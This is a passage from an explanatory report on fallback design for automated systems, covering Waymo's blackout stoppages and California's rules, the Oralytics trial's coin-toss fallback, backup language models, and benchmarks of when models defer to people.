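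Surge staffing avoids some of this trade-off. In the invented example, ten extra workers reduce the number of stopped cars from 286 to 114. Waymo has to train its reserve staff in advance, because each worker needs a certificate for each type of request. The company told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED reports that it could not say how many people it had added. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most important problems first.

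### Who was at fault

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and took full responsibility for its poor communication with the city that evening. It had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. But in its filing to the CPUC, it argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules, since its cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic lights and it had already identified improvements.

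San Francisco is more concerned about what would happen with more cars or in a bigger disaster than about the exact number of blocked streets. It wants the state to require emergency plans from every operator, with stricter rules for larger fleets. Companies would have to consult local agencies about these plans, test them in joint exercises and share data on stops. City officials also object to companies using firefighters and police as free roadside assistance.

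Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He said Waymo lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have problems. The evidence supports him on capacity, but management and software are harder to separate. The cars waited in traffic lanes by design, and a better default for slow answers would have helped whatever the managers did. Suspending the service earlier would have worked best in the afternoon, when the cars could still cross dark intersections without much help.

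Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations. She told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Koopman would also require companies to prove they can cope with an earthquake.

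An earthquake could be harder to handle than the blackout because it might also cut the mobile networks that connect cars to remote staff. Extra staff would then be unable to help, and the cars would have to rely on their default for a lost connection. If they all pulled over at once on streets with rubble or evacuation traffic, they could still block an ambulance. Cummings's backup would therefore not be enough in Koopman's earthquake scenario unless the cars could also clear the road on their own.

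### What California had decided by December 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, while the CPUC oversees passenger services. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the new rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. They partly implement a 2024 state law, so they are not simply a response to the blackout. The legislature also passed Senate Bill 1246 in 2026.

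| Measure | Status | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| DMV rules on emergencies | In force since 1 July 2026 | Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds, and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of a message from local officials |
| Other DMV rules | Adopted in April 2026, some phased in later | Companies must report immobilised cars, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size, area or hours |
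| Senate Bill 1246 | Signed, takes effect on 1 July 2028 | Companies must tell cities where their cars are in a fleetwide failure, and send local technicians to cars they cannot move remotely |
| CPUC decision on driverless services | Proposed on 4 September 2026, with a vote possible from 8 October | Changes to rules on permits, airports and disclosure of operating areas |

The 30-second rule (Digital Policy Alert gives its starting date) deals directly with the hotline. A company can comply by hiring more people to answer the phone, but an ambulance crew also needs someone who can get the car to move.

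The new reports on immobilised cars would miss most of the stops in the blackout. The California State Assembly explains that a car counts as immobilised only if it is stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. More than 96 percent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, so they would not count, however long they lasted. The DMV would learn only about the roughly 60 cars that someone had to move. For those, it would at least learn how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars were stuck together. The CPUC does count stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

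Senate Bill 1246 deals most directly with overload. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This wording could leave a gap, because a company with 70 workers might comply by having 70 good connections if the requirement refers to network connections, or if the maximum is the number of sessions its staff can handle. A stricter earlier version required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a fleet of 3,000, that would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The official summary of the final law mentions no ratio.

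Such a ratio would have been expensive and would not have depended on how often the cars ask for help. A better test might be to simulate a citywide blackout and require the company to show that no car waits longer than a fixed time. The company could then choose between more staff, fewer questions and a smaller fleet.

The law also introduces penalties if a robotaxi blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The car that delayed the ambulance on 20 December would probably have exceeded this limit, but one that held up a fire engine for 20 minutes would not.

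The CPUC has done less. On 14 August 2026 its staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of California, after asking the company how it protects passengers and the public during major disruptions. San Diego's public transport operator had protested, citing the San Francisco blackout as an example of what could happen to its buses and trams. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the protest as outside the scope of the application and left road safety to the DMV. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, has no section on stoppages or emergency planning, although the commission had asked companies about the blackout in the same proceeding.

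The DMV has restricted part of Waymo's service, but not over the blackout. It barred the company from California's freeways because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips* dates the ban to 11 November.

Other events have also affected many cars at once. Engadget reports that on 4 July 2026 heavy holiday traffic in San Francisco left Waymo cars stranded until their batteries ran out, and the company had to have them towed. A blackout flag would not have helped, because the traffic lights were not the problem. An operator that prepares for such causes one at a time will always be unprepared for the next new one, so it also needs a general limit, such as sending out no more cars when too many of those already on the road need help.

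## An oral-health trial that fell back on random choice

A service that falls back on a substitute method doesn't have to wait for a person, so it avoids the queue that trapped Waymo's taxis. But its decisions can get worse without anyone noticing. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, used one of the simplest possible substitutes, the equivalent of a coin toss. Its developers published a log of when the fallback ran.

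In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe testing the app on 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send a prompt in the hour before the person usually brushed. The prompt might contain feedback on recent brushing, a question and answer, or news of a small gift.

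The algorithm estimated how much a prompt would improve a participant's brushing, given the time of day, their brushing over the past week, the number of prompts they had recently received and whether they had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it updated its estimates with data from all participants. The stronger the evidence that a prompt would help, the more likely the algorithm was to send one. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the probability of a prompt always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8.

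### A saved schedule and a coin toss

Each morning the system drew up a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, although it needed only that day's two decisions. The phone fetched the new schedule when the participant opened the app. If the central service was down, the phone followed the last schedule it had fetched.

An old schedule is based on less information than a new one. Its first two weeks were based on the person's most recent brushing data and the assumption that they had not opened the app, since opening it would have fetched a newer schedule. After that, each prompt had a 0.5 probability of being sent. The phone also used the old schedule whenever someone left the app closed, so this fallback was used regularly, as Amazon's engineers recommend.

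The system used random choice for a different failure, when the service was running but could not work out a participant's schedule. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the algorithm could not retrieve the data it needed, the system chose among the options with equal probability. A third fallback protected the learning process by storing damaged or incomplete data but leaving it out of the weekly update.

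| What failed | Dates | Participants affected per day | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the algorithm's own database | 30 October and 17 November 2023, 21 February 2024 | 1, 1 and 5 | Chose at random |
| The whole algorithm service | 16–17 November 2023, 24–25 January 2024 | 23 or 24 | Followed the saved schedule |
| Fetching data on app use | 25–30 November and 15–16 December 2023 | 1 | Left the data out of the update |

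(The published log dates five of the entries in the last row to late 2024, after the trial had ended. These are presumably typing errors.)

If each failure affected both of a day's decisions, the trial used the coin toss for 14 of its 11,060 decisions, or about one in 800. It used the saved schedule for 188 decisions during the two outages. The developers restarted the database after each failure but had not found the cause when they published the log. Data on app use went missing the first time because the central program ignored requests above a certain limit, which the trial exceeded as it added participants.

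Fourteen decisions are too few to show whether people brushed worse after a random choice. Every participant also used the app with the algorithm, so the trial had no comparison group whose prompts were always random.

### Failures that the fallbacks missed

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that none of the three fallbacks caught. The central program did not wait long enough for the algorithm to finish all the schedules, so it sent some participants blank ones. A phone with a blank schedule sends no prompts and looks the same as a phone whose owner needs none that day. Staff noticed the problem because their dashboard showed how many prompts each person was due to receive, and developers fixed it on the next business day.

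The same research group ran a second trial, MiWaves, with 122 young adults who wanted help using less cannabis. Its fallback was also a coin toss, but the central program that made the toss ran on the same cloud computer as the algorithm. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that this computer twice ran short of memory. The algorithm crashed and the central program malfunctioned, so the fallback was at risk just when the trial needed it. In Oralytics, the saved schedule was on the participant's own phone and could keep working if every server failed.

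### Why the researchers needed to know the odds

The researchers wanted to learn from the data whether prompts work, and for this they needed to know how likely each prompt had been. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing for everyone. Weak brushers manage 40 seconds without a prompt and strong brushers 100. The algorithm sends prompts to weak brushers with a probability of 0.8 and to strong brushers with a probability of 0.2, and it makes 100 decisions about each group. (These numbers are invented.)

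| | Weak brushers | Strong brushers | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 80 decisions, 50 seconds | 20 decisions, 110 seconds | 62 seconds | 80 seconds |
| No prompt | 20 decisions, 40 seconds | 80 decisions, 100 seconds | 88 seconds | 70 seconds |

In the simple averages, prompts appear to reduce brushing by 26 seconds because most prompts went to people who brush badly anyway. To correct this, a statistician divides each decision's weight by the probability of the action taken, whether that was sending a prompt or not. A strong brusher who got a prompt counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), and a weak brusher who got one counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8). The weighted averages give the true effect, an increase of 10 seconds. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) sets out a more general method that uses such weights.

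Suppose the system also makes 100 decisions about weak brushers by coin toss during a long outage. If the log records their probability as 0.5, each of them counts twice and the estimate is still 10 seconds. If the log wrongly records the algorithm's usual 0.8, the estimate almost doubles, to 19.5 seconds. The real trial had far too few coin tosses for such an error to matter much, but a service with frequent outages might have enough.

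Sending nobody a prompt would have been a simpler fallback, but researchers couldn't have used those decisions to learn what a prompt would have done. The algorithm's probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1 for the same reason. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) recommends storing the probability at every decision, along with the result and whether the prompt arrived. According to *Data integration methods for micro-randomized trials* (2024), statisticians can estimate unknown probabilities if they know the general form of the rule that produced them, but this is harder if the rule changed during an outage that nobody recorded.

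Oralytics saved the probabilities, the inputs, the software versions and the seeds of its random number generators so that researchers could later rerun its decisions. When a fallback ran, staff received an automatic email, and the developers recorded the time, the people affected and the repair. HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity, kept a less complete record. Ghosh and colleagues report that step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm used estimates instead. Nobody stored the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them, so some of the algorithm's decisions could not be reconstructed.

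Good fallbacks don't protect data from every fault. In Oralytics, a separate engineering problem spoiled the records of seven participants. Those records covered 980 decisions, 70 times as many as the coin-toss fallback made.

### Why a coin toss was acceptable for toothbrushing

A wrong decision did very little harm. Someone who missed a useful prompt might brush badly once, and someone who got an unnecessary one could ignore it. Many prompts were useless even when everything worked. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 47.6 percent of the 1,808 half-days when a participant both received a prompt and brushed, the brushing came before the prompt.

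Both options were also safe, at least for a short time. Participants normally received a prompt in about 34 percent of half-days, or about 0.7 a day, while a coin toss would send one a day on average. Over 70 days, the extra prompts could annoy people enough to make them drop out, but the logged failures lasted only a day. The algorithm also chose partly by chance, so it could have made any choice the coin toss made on the same day.

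Finally, the coin toss did not make the app tell anyone something false. It determined whether a prompt was sent, and advice to look after one's teeth is still good when sent at random. Another part of the system chose the text of each prompt, in the same way whether or not the algorithm was working.

### The same test for urgent patients

A tool that ranks emergency patients meets none of the three conditions. With the invented costs from the clinic example, tossing a coin costs an average of 29.75 per case, compared with 50 for treating everyone as routine and 9.50 for treating everyone as urgent. A coin toss between two options has an expected cost equal to the average of theirs, so it can never do better than the better option. Choosing at random makes sense only if it has some other benefit, such as the data it provides in Oralytics.

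Sorting the queue at random is no safer. If 40 patients are waiting and a nurse sees one every five minutes, a patient with a heart attack has a one in four chance of waiting at least two and a half hours. The numbered list would also mislead staff, who would assume that the patient at the top was the most urgent. Sorting patients by order of arrival is also poor, but everyone understands it.

A simple, tested rule can do much better than chance, as with the question about chest pain and breathing on the clinic's intake form. But a rule makes the same mistakes every time. If it misses people who describe their chest pain in unusual words, it will miss all of them until the outage ends, whereas random errors affect everyone equally. The keyword matcher that Bayizere removed from KinyaMed had this weakness.

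Recruitment falls between these cases. The employer with 500 unassessed applicants could draw 150 of them by lot for a telephone interview. On average, this would pass men and women at the same rate, unlike the keyword filter, and would cost almost nothing. But it would select only about 45 of the 150 people the tool would have chosen. The other 350 applicants would also receive an automated rejection, which raises legal problems in the EU. A lottery would be easier to defend among applicants whose applications recruiters have already read and rated equally.

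### Switching to another language model

Many companies build products on a language model that runs on its developer's servers, and plan to switch to a competitor's model if it goes down. After the outage of 3 September 2026, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, recommended using several models, along with fallback workflows and continuity plans, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

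Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, still had problems that day and blamed the faults at Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. These models may have been less independent than they looked. SpaceX traced the Grok outage to its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. OpenAI attributed its fault to a routing error, though some users suspected that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. A buyer should therefore ask its main and backup suppliers which data centres they use, and whether the backup has capacity reserved for an emergency.

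Even if the second model is running, it may not be a safe replacement. Suppose the clinic's usual model gives each message an urgency score from 0 to 100, and the software marks scores of 70 or more as urgent. The usual model scores 95 percent of urgent messages at 70 or above. The backup ranks messages equally well but tends to score them lower, so only 60 percent of urgent messages reach 70. With ten urgent messages an hour, the clinic would go from missing one every two hours to missing four every hour. A threshold of 50 might solve the problem, but the clinic can't work that out during an outage.

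The clinic therefore has to test the backup in advance, with the same instructions and software that it will use in an emergency. The same instructions can produce answers in different formats from different models. If the software looks for the word "URGENT" at the start of an answer and the backup puts it at the end, every message could end up in the routine pile. The test also has to be fairly large. If the backup misses none of 60 urgent messages, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5 percent. Since only one message in 20 is urgent, the clinic would need about 1,200 incoming messages to find those 60. It should repeat the test when either supplier changes its model. Trella and colleagues add that language models can give different answers to the same input, so they will need monitoring and fallbacks beyond those in Oralytics.

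The clinic should record which model and version scored each message, and which instructions and threshold it used. If a doctor later discovers that the backup missed certain patients, the clinic can find everyone the backup scored. The provider needs much of this information for its AI Act documentation anyway.

Nurses need to know about the switch if it should change what they do. For example, they may have learned that the usual model overrates headaches, and the backup may underrate them. A line such as "Backup model since 14:05. Read routine messages again before closing them" would be enough. Patients may also need to know, because their messages are now going to a different company. The clinic should settle the contract and privacy notice before the first outage. If the backup only corrects spelling in internal notes, a log entry will probably do.

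The clinic could also run the backup all the time on a small share of messages, without showing nurses the results. At 200 messages an hour, a random 5 percent would be 240 messages a day scored by both the main model and the backup, about 12 of them urgent. The clinic would have its 60 urgent test cases in five days, provided a clinician recorded which messages really were urgent.

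## Testing whether language models choose the fallback when they should

A model can be running normally and still be unsuited to decide a particular case. Google's eye-screening tool rejected photographs it could not grade, and Waymo's cars sometimes request confirmation, but a language model will usually answer any text it receives. Designers who want it to pass difficult cases to a person have to give it a rule for doing so and test whether it follows it.

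### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for choosing between a model's answer and referral to a person. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and *c* to a referral. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, using it carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so referral has the lower penalty whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*.

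With *c* = 0.1, ten referrals are as bad as one error, and the threshold is 0.9. An answer with a 0.97 probability of being correct has an expected loss of 0.03, so the system should use it. At 0.8 the expected loss is 0.2, twice that of a referral, so the system should refer the question. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know *p* exactly. It should use the answer whether *p* is 0.93 or 0.98, since both are above the threshold.

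The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the clinic assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a missed urgent case, 10 to a false alarm and 8 to an immediate review. Review then has the lowest expected penalty when a message has between a 0.8 and a 20 percent chance of being urgent. If reviewers have an hour's backlog, the penalty for review rises to 9 and the range shrinks to between 0.9 and 10 percent. Once the wait reaches about 1.9 hours, no message is worth referring. A clinic that keeps using the thresholds it set for quiet periods will therefore refer too many messages when reviewers are busy.

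Chow's rule does badly when the model's probabilities are significantly wrong, according to research cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). Suppose a referral costs a tenth as much as an error. If an overconfident model reports 0.95 for 1,000 answers and only 800 are correct, the rule uses all of them and produces 200 errors, although referring them all would have cost only as much as 100 errors. If an underconfident model reports 0.85 for 1,000 answers and 970 are correct, the rule refers them all, which costs as much as 100 errors and avoids only 30. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) finds that language models can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on the model and the subject.

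*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides data for checking the 0.9 threshold. They tested Jev, a "typed decision model" that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Such a model receives a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns only a probability for each answer, so a program can apply a threshold directly. The questions were about whether patients' records met the kind of conditions used to select people for clinical trials. The table includes only answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9.

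| Source of the records | Answers | Wrong | Cost of using them | Cost of referring them all, at *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT, mostly synthetic summaries | 195 | 19 (9.7%) | 19 | 19.5 |
| MIMIC-III, hospital notes | 174 | 20 (11.5%) | 20 | 17.4 |
| MIMIC-IV, hospital records with recurring questions | 549 | 19 (3.5%) | 19 | 54.9 |

On the MIMIC-III notes, having a person check every one of these confident answers would have been cheaper. The threshold worked well on MIMIC-IV, so a hospital that had tested Jev only on that dataset would have had no reason to doubt the threshold. Jev's answers were counted as wrong when they disagreed with the dataset's label, and no clinician rechecked the disagreements.

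### Lost in the fallback

Designers can also give the model an answer option, called "Other" or "Defer", that sends the case to a person or a stronger model. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether typed decision models choose this option when their instructions require it.

The Paired Fallback Robustness test gives the model the same text four times, each time with 15 ordinary options and one fallback. In two of the requests, the correct category is among the ordinary options, so the model should choose it. In the other two, a wrong category replaces it, which makes the fallback correct. The test also defines the fallback in two equivalent ways, either by listing the categories it covers or by saying that it covers every category without an option of its own. The model passes only if it gets all four requests right.

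One text was the question "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?", whose category is distance.

| Ordinary options | Correct answer | Model's answer when the fallback's categories are listed | Model's answer when the fallback means "everything else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include distance | Distance | Distance | Distance |
| Include mountain instead of distance | Fallback | Fallback | Mountain |

The model in this example was Intern-Decision. The other three were Kev, JevK5 and SemIf, all open models of about 4 billion parameters. The texts came from three public datasets: 450 requests from CLINC150 (which covers many everyday subjects), 385 customer banking questions from BANKING77 and 500 general questions from TREC50. The table shows the share of texts that passed.

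| Model | CLINC150 | BANKING77 | TREC50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 80.2% | 81.0% | 64.0% |
| SemIf | 58.2% | 57.7% | 45.6% |
| Intern-Decision | 52.0% | 50.6% | 18.2% |
| JevK5 | 40.9% | 33.5% | 20.8% |

Many of these failures occurred even though the model understood the text. In a separate task, Intern-Decision put 329 of the 500 TREC50 questions in the right category. On those 329, with the "everything else" wording, it was right 97.9 percent of the time when the category had its own option and 23.1 percent of the time when it should have used the fallback. On a smaller set of questions, the researchers told JevK5 the correct category. It chose every ordinary option correctly but used the fallback in only 14.8 percent of the cases that needed it. Kev handled almost every BANKING77 case correctly when it received only the category, so the weakness is not universal.

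Small changes in wording also affected when the models chose the fallback. On CLINC150, JevK5's success at choosing the fallback differed by only 1.8 percentage points between the two wordings, but a third of its individual choices changed. Renaming SemIf's fallback from "Other" to "None" reduced its correct use on TREC50 questions from 53.1 to 29.7 percent. A team that corrects an option's label could therefore change which cases reach a person.

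The researchers then tried a rule close to Chow's. They gave each model estimates of how well a fast and a slow system would answer, the extra cost of the slow one and a weight for that cost. In one example, the fast system scored 0.80 and the slow one 0.95, with a weighted cost of 0.10. Deferring to the slow system was right, because 0.95 minus 0.10 is 0.85, which is more than 0.80. Each of 128 texts appeared twice, once with a weight that made the fast system the right choice and once with a weight that made deferring right. No model got both versions of any text right, and SemIf and JevK5 never deferred. When the researchers supplied the two totals to compare, Kev and JevK5 were right every time, while SemIf still failed on more than half of the pairs. Designers should therefore have a program do the arithmetic instead of putting *c* in the model's instructions.

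The test covered only models that were running and answered every request, so the results don't apply to real outages or timeouts. Nobody reviewed the cases that reached the fallback, so the test doesn't show whether referral would have led to better decisions. Each text had a known category and one correct destination, whereas real services also receive requests that fit no category. The fallback was the correct choice for half of the requests, probably a far larger share than in most services. The models were small, and Jev was not among them.

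In *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, Lu and Wu (2026) tested Jev and Laya, an open model, on requests that included some fitting none of the available categories. With ten categories to choose from, Jev rejected 75 percent of the requests that fit none of them and 3.1 percent of those it could have answered. Laya rejected 99 percent and 48.8 percent, respectively. Which model is better depends on the cost of a referral.

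### Referral in medicine and hiring

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that even very accurate medical models often answer when they should abstain. Adding an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model or asking the model to reason step by step.

Models that are given a fallback option may still fail to choose it when they should. He and colleagues let the models answer that a record contained insufficient information. This was the correct answer to 142 of the MIMIC-III questions, but Qwen Flash, an ordinary language model, gave a definite answer to 128 of them, and Jev did so for 62. Of 180 answerable questions, Qwen wrongly reported insufficient information for 2 and Jev for 10.

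Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, separated two reasons for not answering by letting models diagnose a patient, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. They gave versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT the same 50 synthetic cases, each with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the evidence. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the resulting 200 descriptions. Even with all the evidence, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases.

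When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. Adding the extra options prevented 14 of the wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the correct ones. Including cases that changed in other ways, the number of correct diagnoses fell by 27, while the number of wrong ones changed by only two.

No one had established which of the 200 cases a model should defer, and people may disagree about the answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician judged that the model should have deferred in one case even though it had given the expected answer, because the diagnosis would become clear only with time. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), most of the models settled on an urgency level after only a quarter or half of the conversation with a patient, while expert clinicians tended to wait longer.

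For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of CVs with a known right answer. The model should choose a candidate who has all the other's relevant qualifications and more, and abstain if the two are equally qualified. In practice, abstaining could mean asking a recruiter.

| Model | Job | Abstained when one candidate was better | Chose a candidate when both were equal |
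|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Software engineer | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | Nurse practitioner | 7% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Software engineer | 4% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Nurse practitioner | 14% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Software engineer | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nurse practitioner | 40% | 1% |

An employer that counted only needless referrals for the engineering job would rate Gemma as highly as GPT-5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5's results for nurses show why an employer should test each type of job separately.

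*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited four language models using 210 CVs and found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements. An employer could therefore ask the model for a score and have a program send CVs with mid-range scores to recruiters.

### Triggers inside and outside the model

Many referrals to a person don't need the model's judgement. A program can time a reply, notice an empty field or measure how dark a photograph is, then refer the case whatever the model would have answered. Ordinary code applies these rules every time, and developers can test them with deliberately faulty inputs. A rule can still be badly chosen. For example, a check for empty fields misses a field containing "unknown".

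| Trigger | What detects it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| No reply within ten seconds | A timer | Whether the default starts |
| A required field is empty | Ordinary code | Records with missing or meaningless entries |
| The photograph is too dark | A measurement with a fixed limit | Whether the limit separates usable from unusable pictures |
| Two readers disagree | A comparison of their answers | How often both make the same mistake |
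| The model reports a low probability | The model, then ordinary code | Wrong answers above the threshold and right ones below it |
| The model chooses "Other" or "Defer" | The model | Missed and needless referrals |

Breast screening already sends a case to arbitration when the two readers of a mammogram disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. This halved independent human reads without reducing cancer detection, but arbitration rose by 38 percent. In another evaluation, total human reads fell by 41 percent and arbitration rose by 11 percent.

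Disagreement between two models is a less reliable sign of error when they make the same mistakes. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers, describes a study of Jev's most confident errors in grading texts. Other language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts.

Code can also handle part of a decision that starts with the model. Xie and colleagues had Intern-Decision name the category of each TREC50 question, and a program then looked up whether that category belonged to the fallback. With the "everything else" wording, the share of questions handled correctly both when their own option was available and when it wasn't rose from 21.0 to 65.8 percent. But the program also sent 22.8 percent of questions to the fallback needlessly, because the model had put them in the wrong category.

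Where the model still decides when to refer, designers need to know how often it misses a referral and how often it makes a needless one. On TREC50, lowering the threshold for the fallback raised Intern-Decision's correct use of it from 22.6 to 75.6 percent, but needless use rose from 1.4 to 20.6 percent. If the clinic's model had the same rates and 20 of the 200 messages an hour needed a nurse, missed referrals would fall from about 15 an hour to 5. Total referrals would rise from 7 to 52 an hour, more than the 25 that the reviewers can handle.

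The clinic has to measure these rates on its own messages. Lu and Wu set a rejection threshold for Jev on encyclopaedia entries and applied it to texts about emotions, where it rejected 69.3 percent of the inputs that Jev could have answered. A threshold set on the emotion texts never rejected anything in the other tasks. The amount of review can also vary widely within one project. Tang and Zheng cite a study of crash reports in which people had to check 0.8 percent of the flagged records to reach 90 percent precision overall, but up to 72 percent for some variables.

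Nurses can easily count needless referrals in their queue, but to find missed ones, a nurse has to read a random sample of the messages the model decided alone, as in the heart-monitoring example. If she finds that three out of 100 should have been referred, the true share could be from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent, so the clinic will need several more samples before it can safely adjust the threshold.
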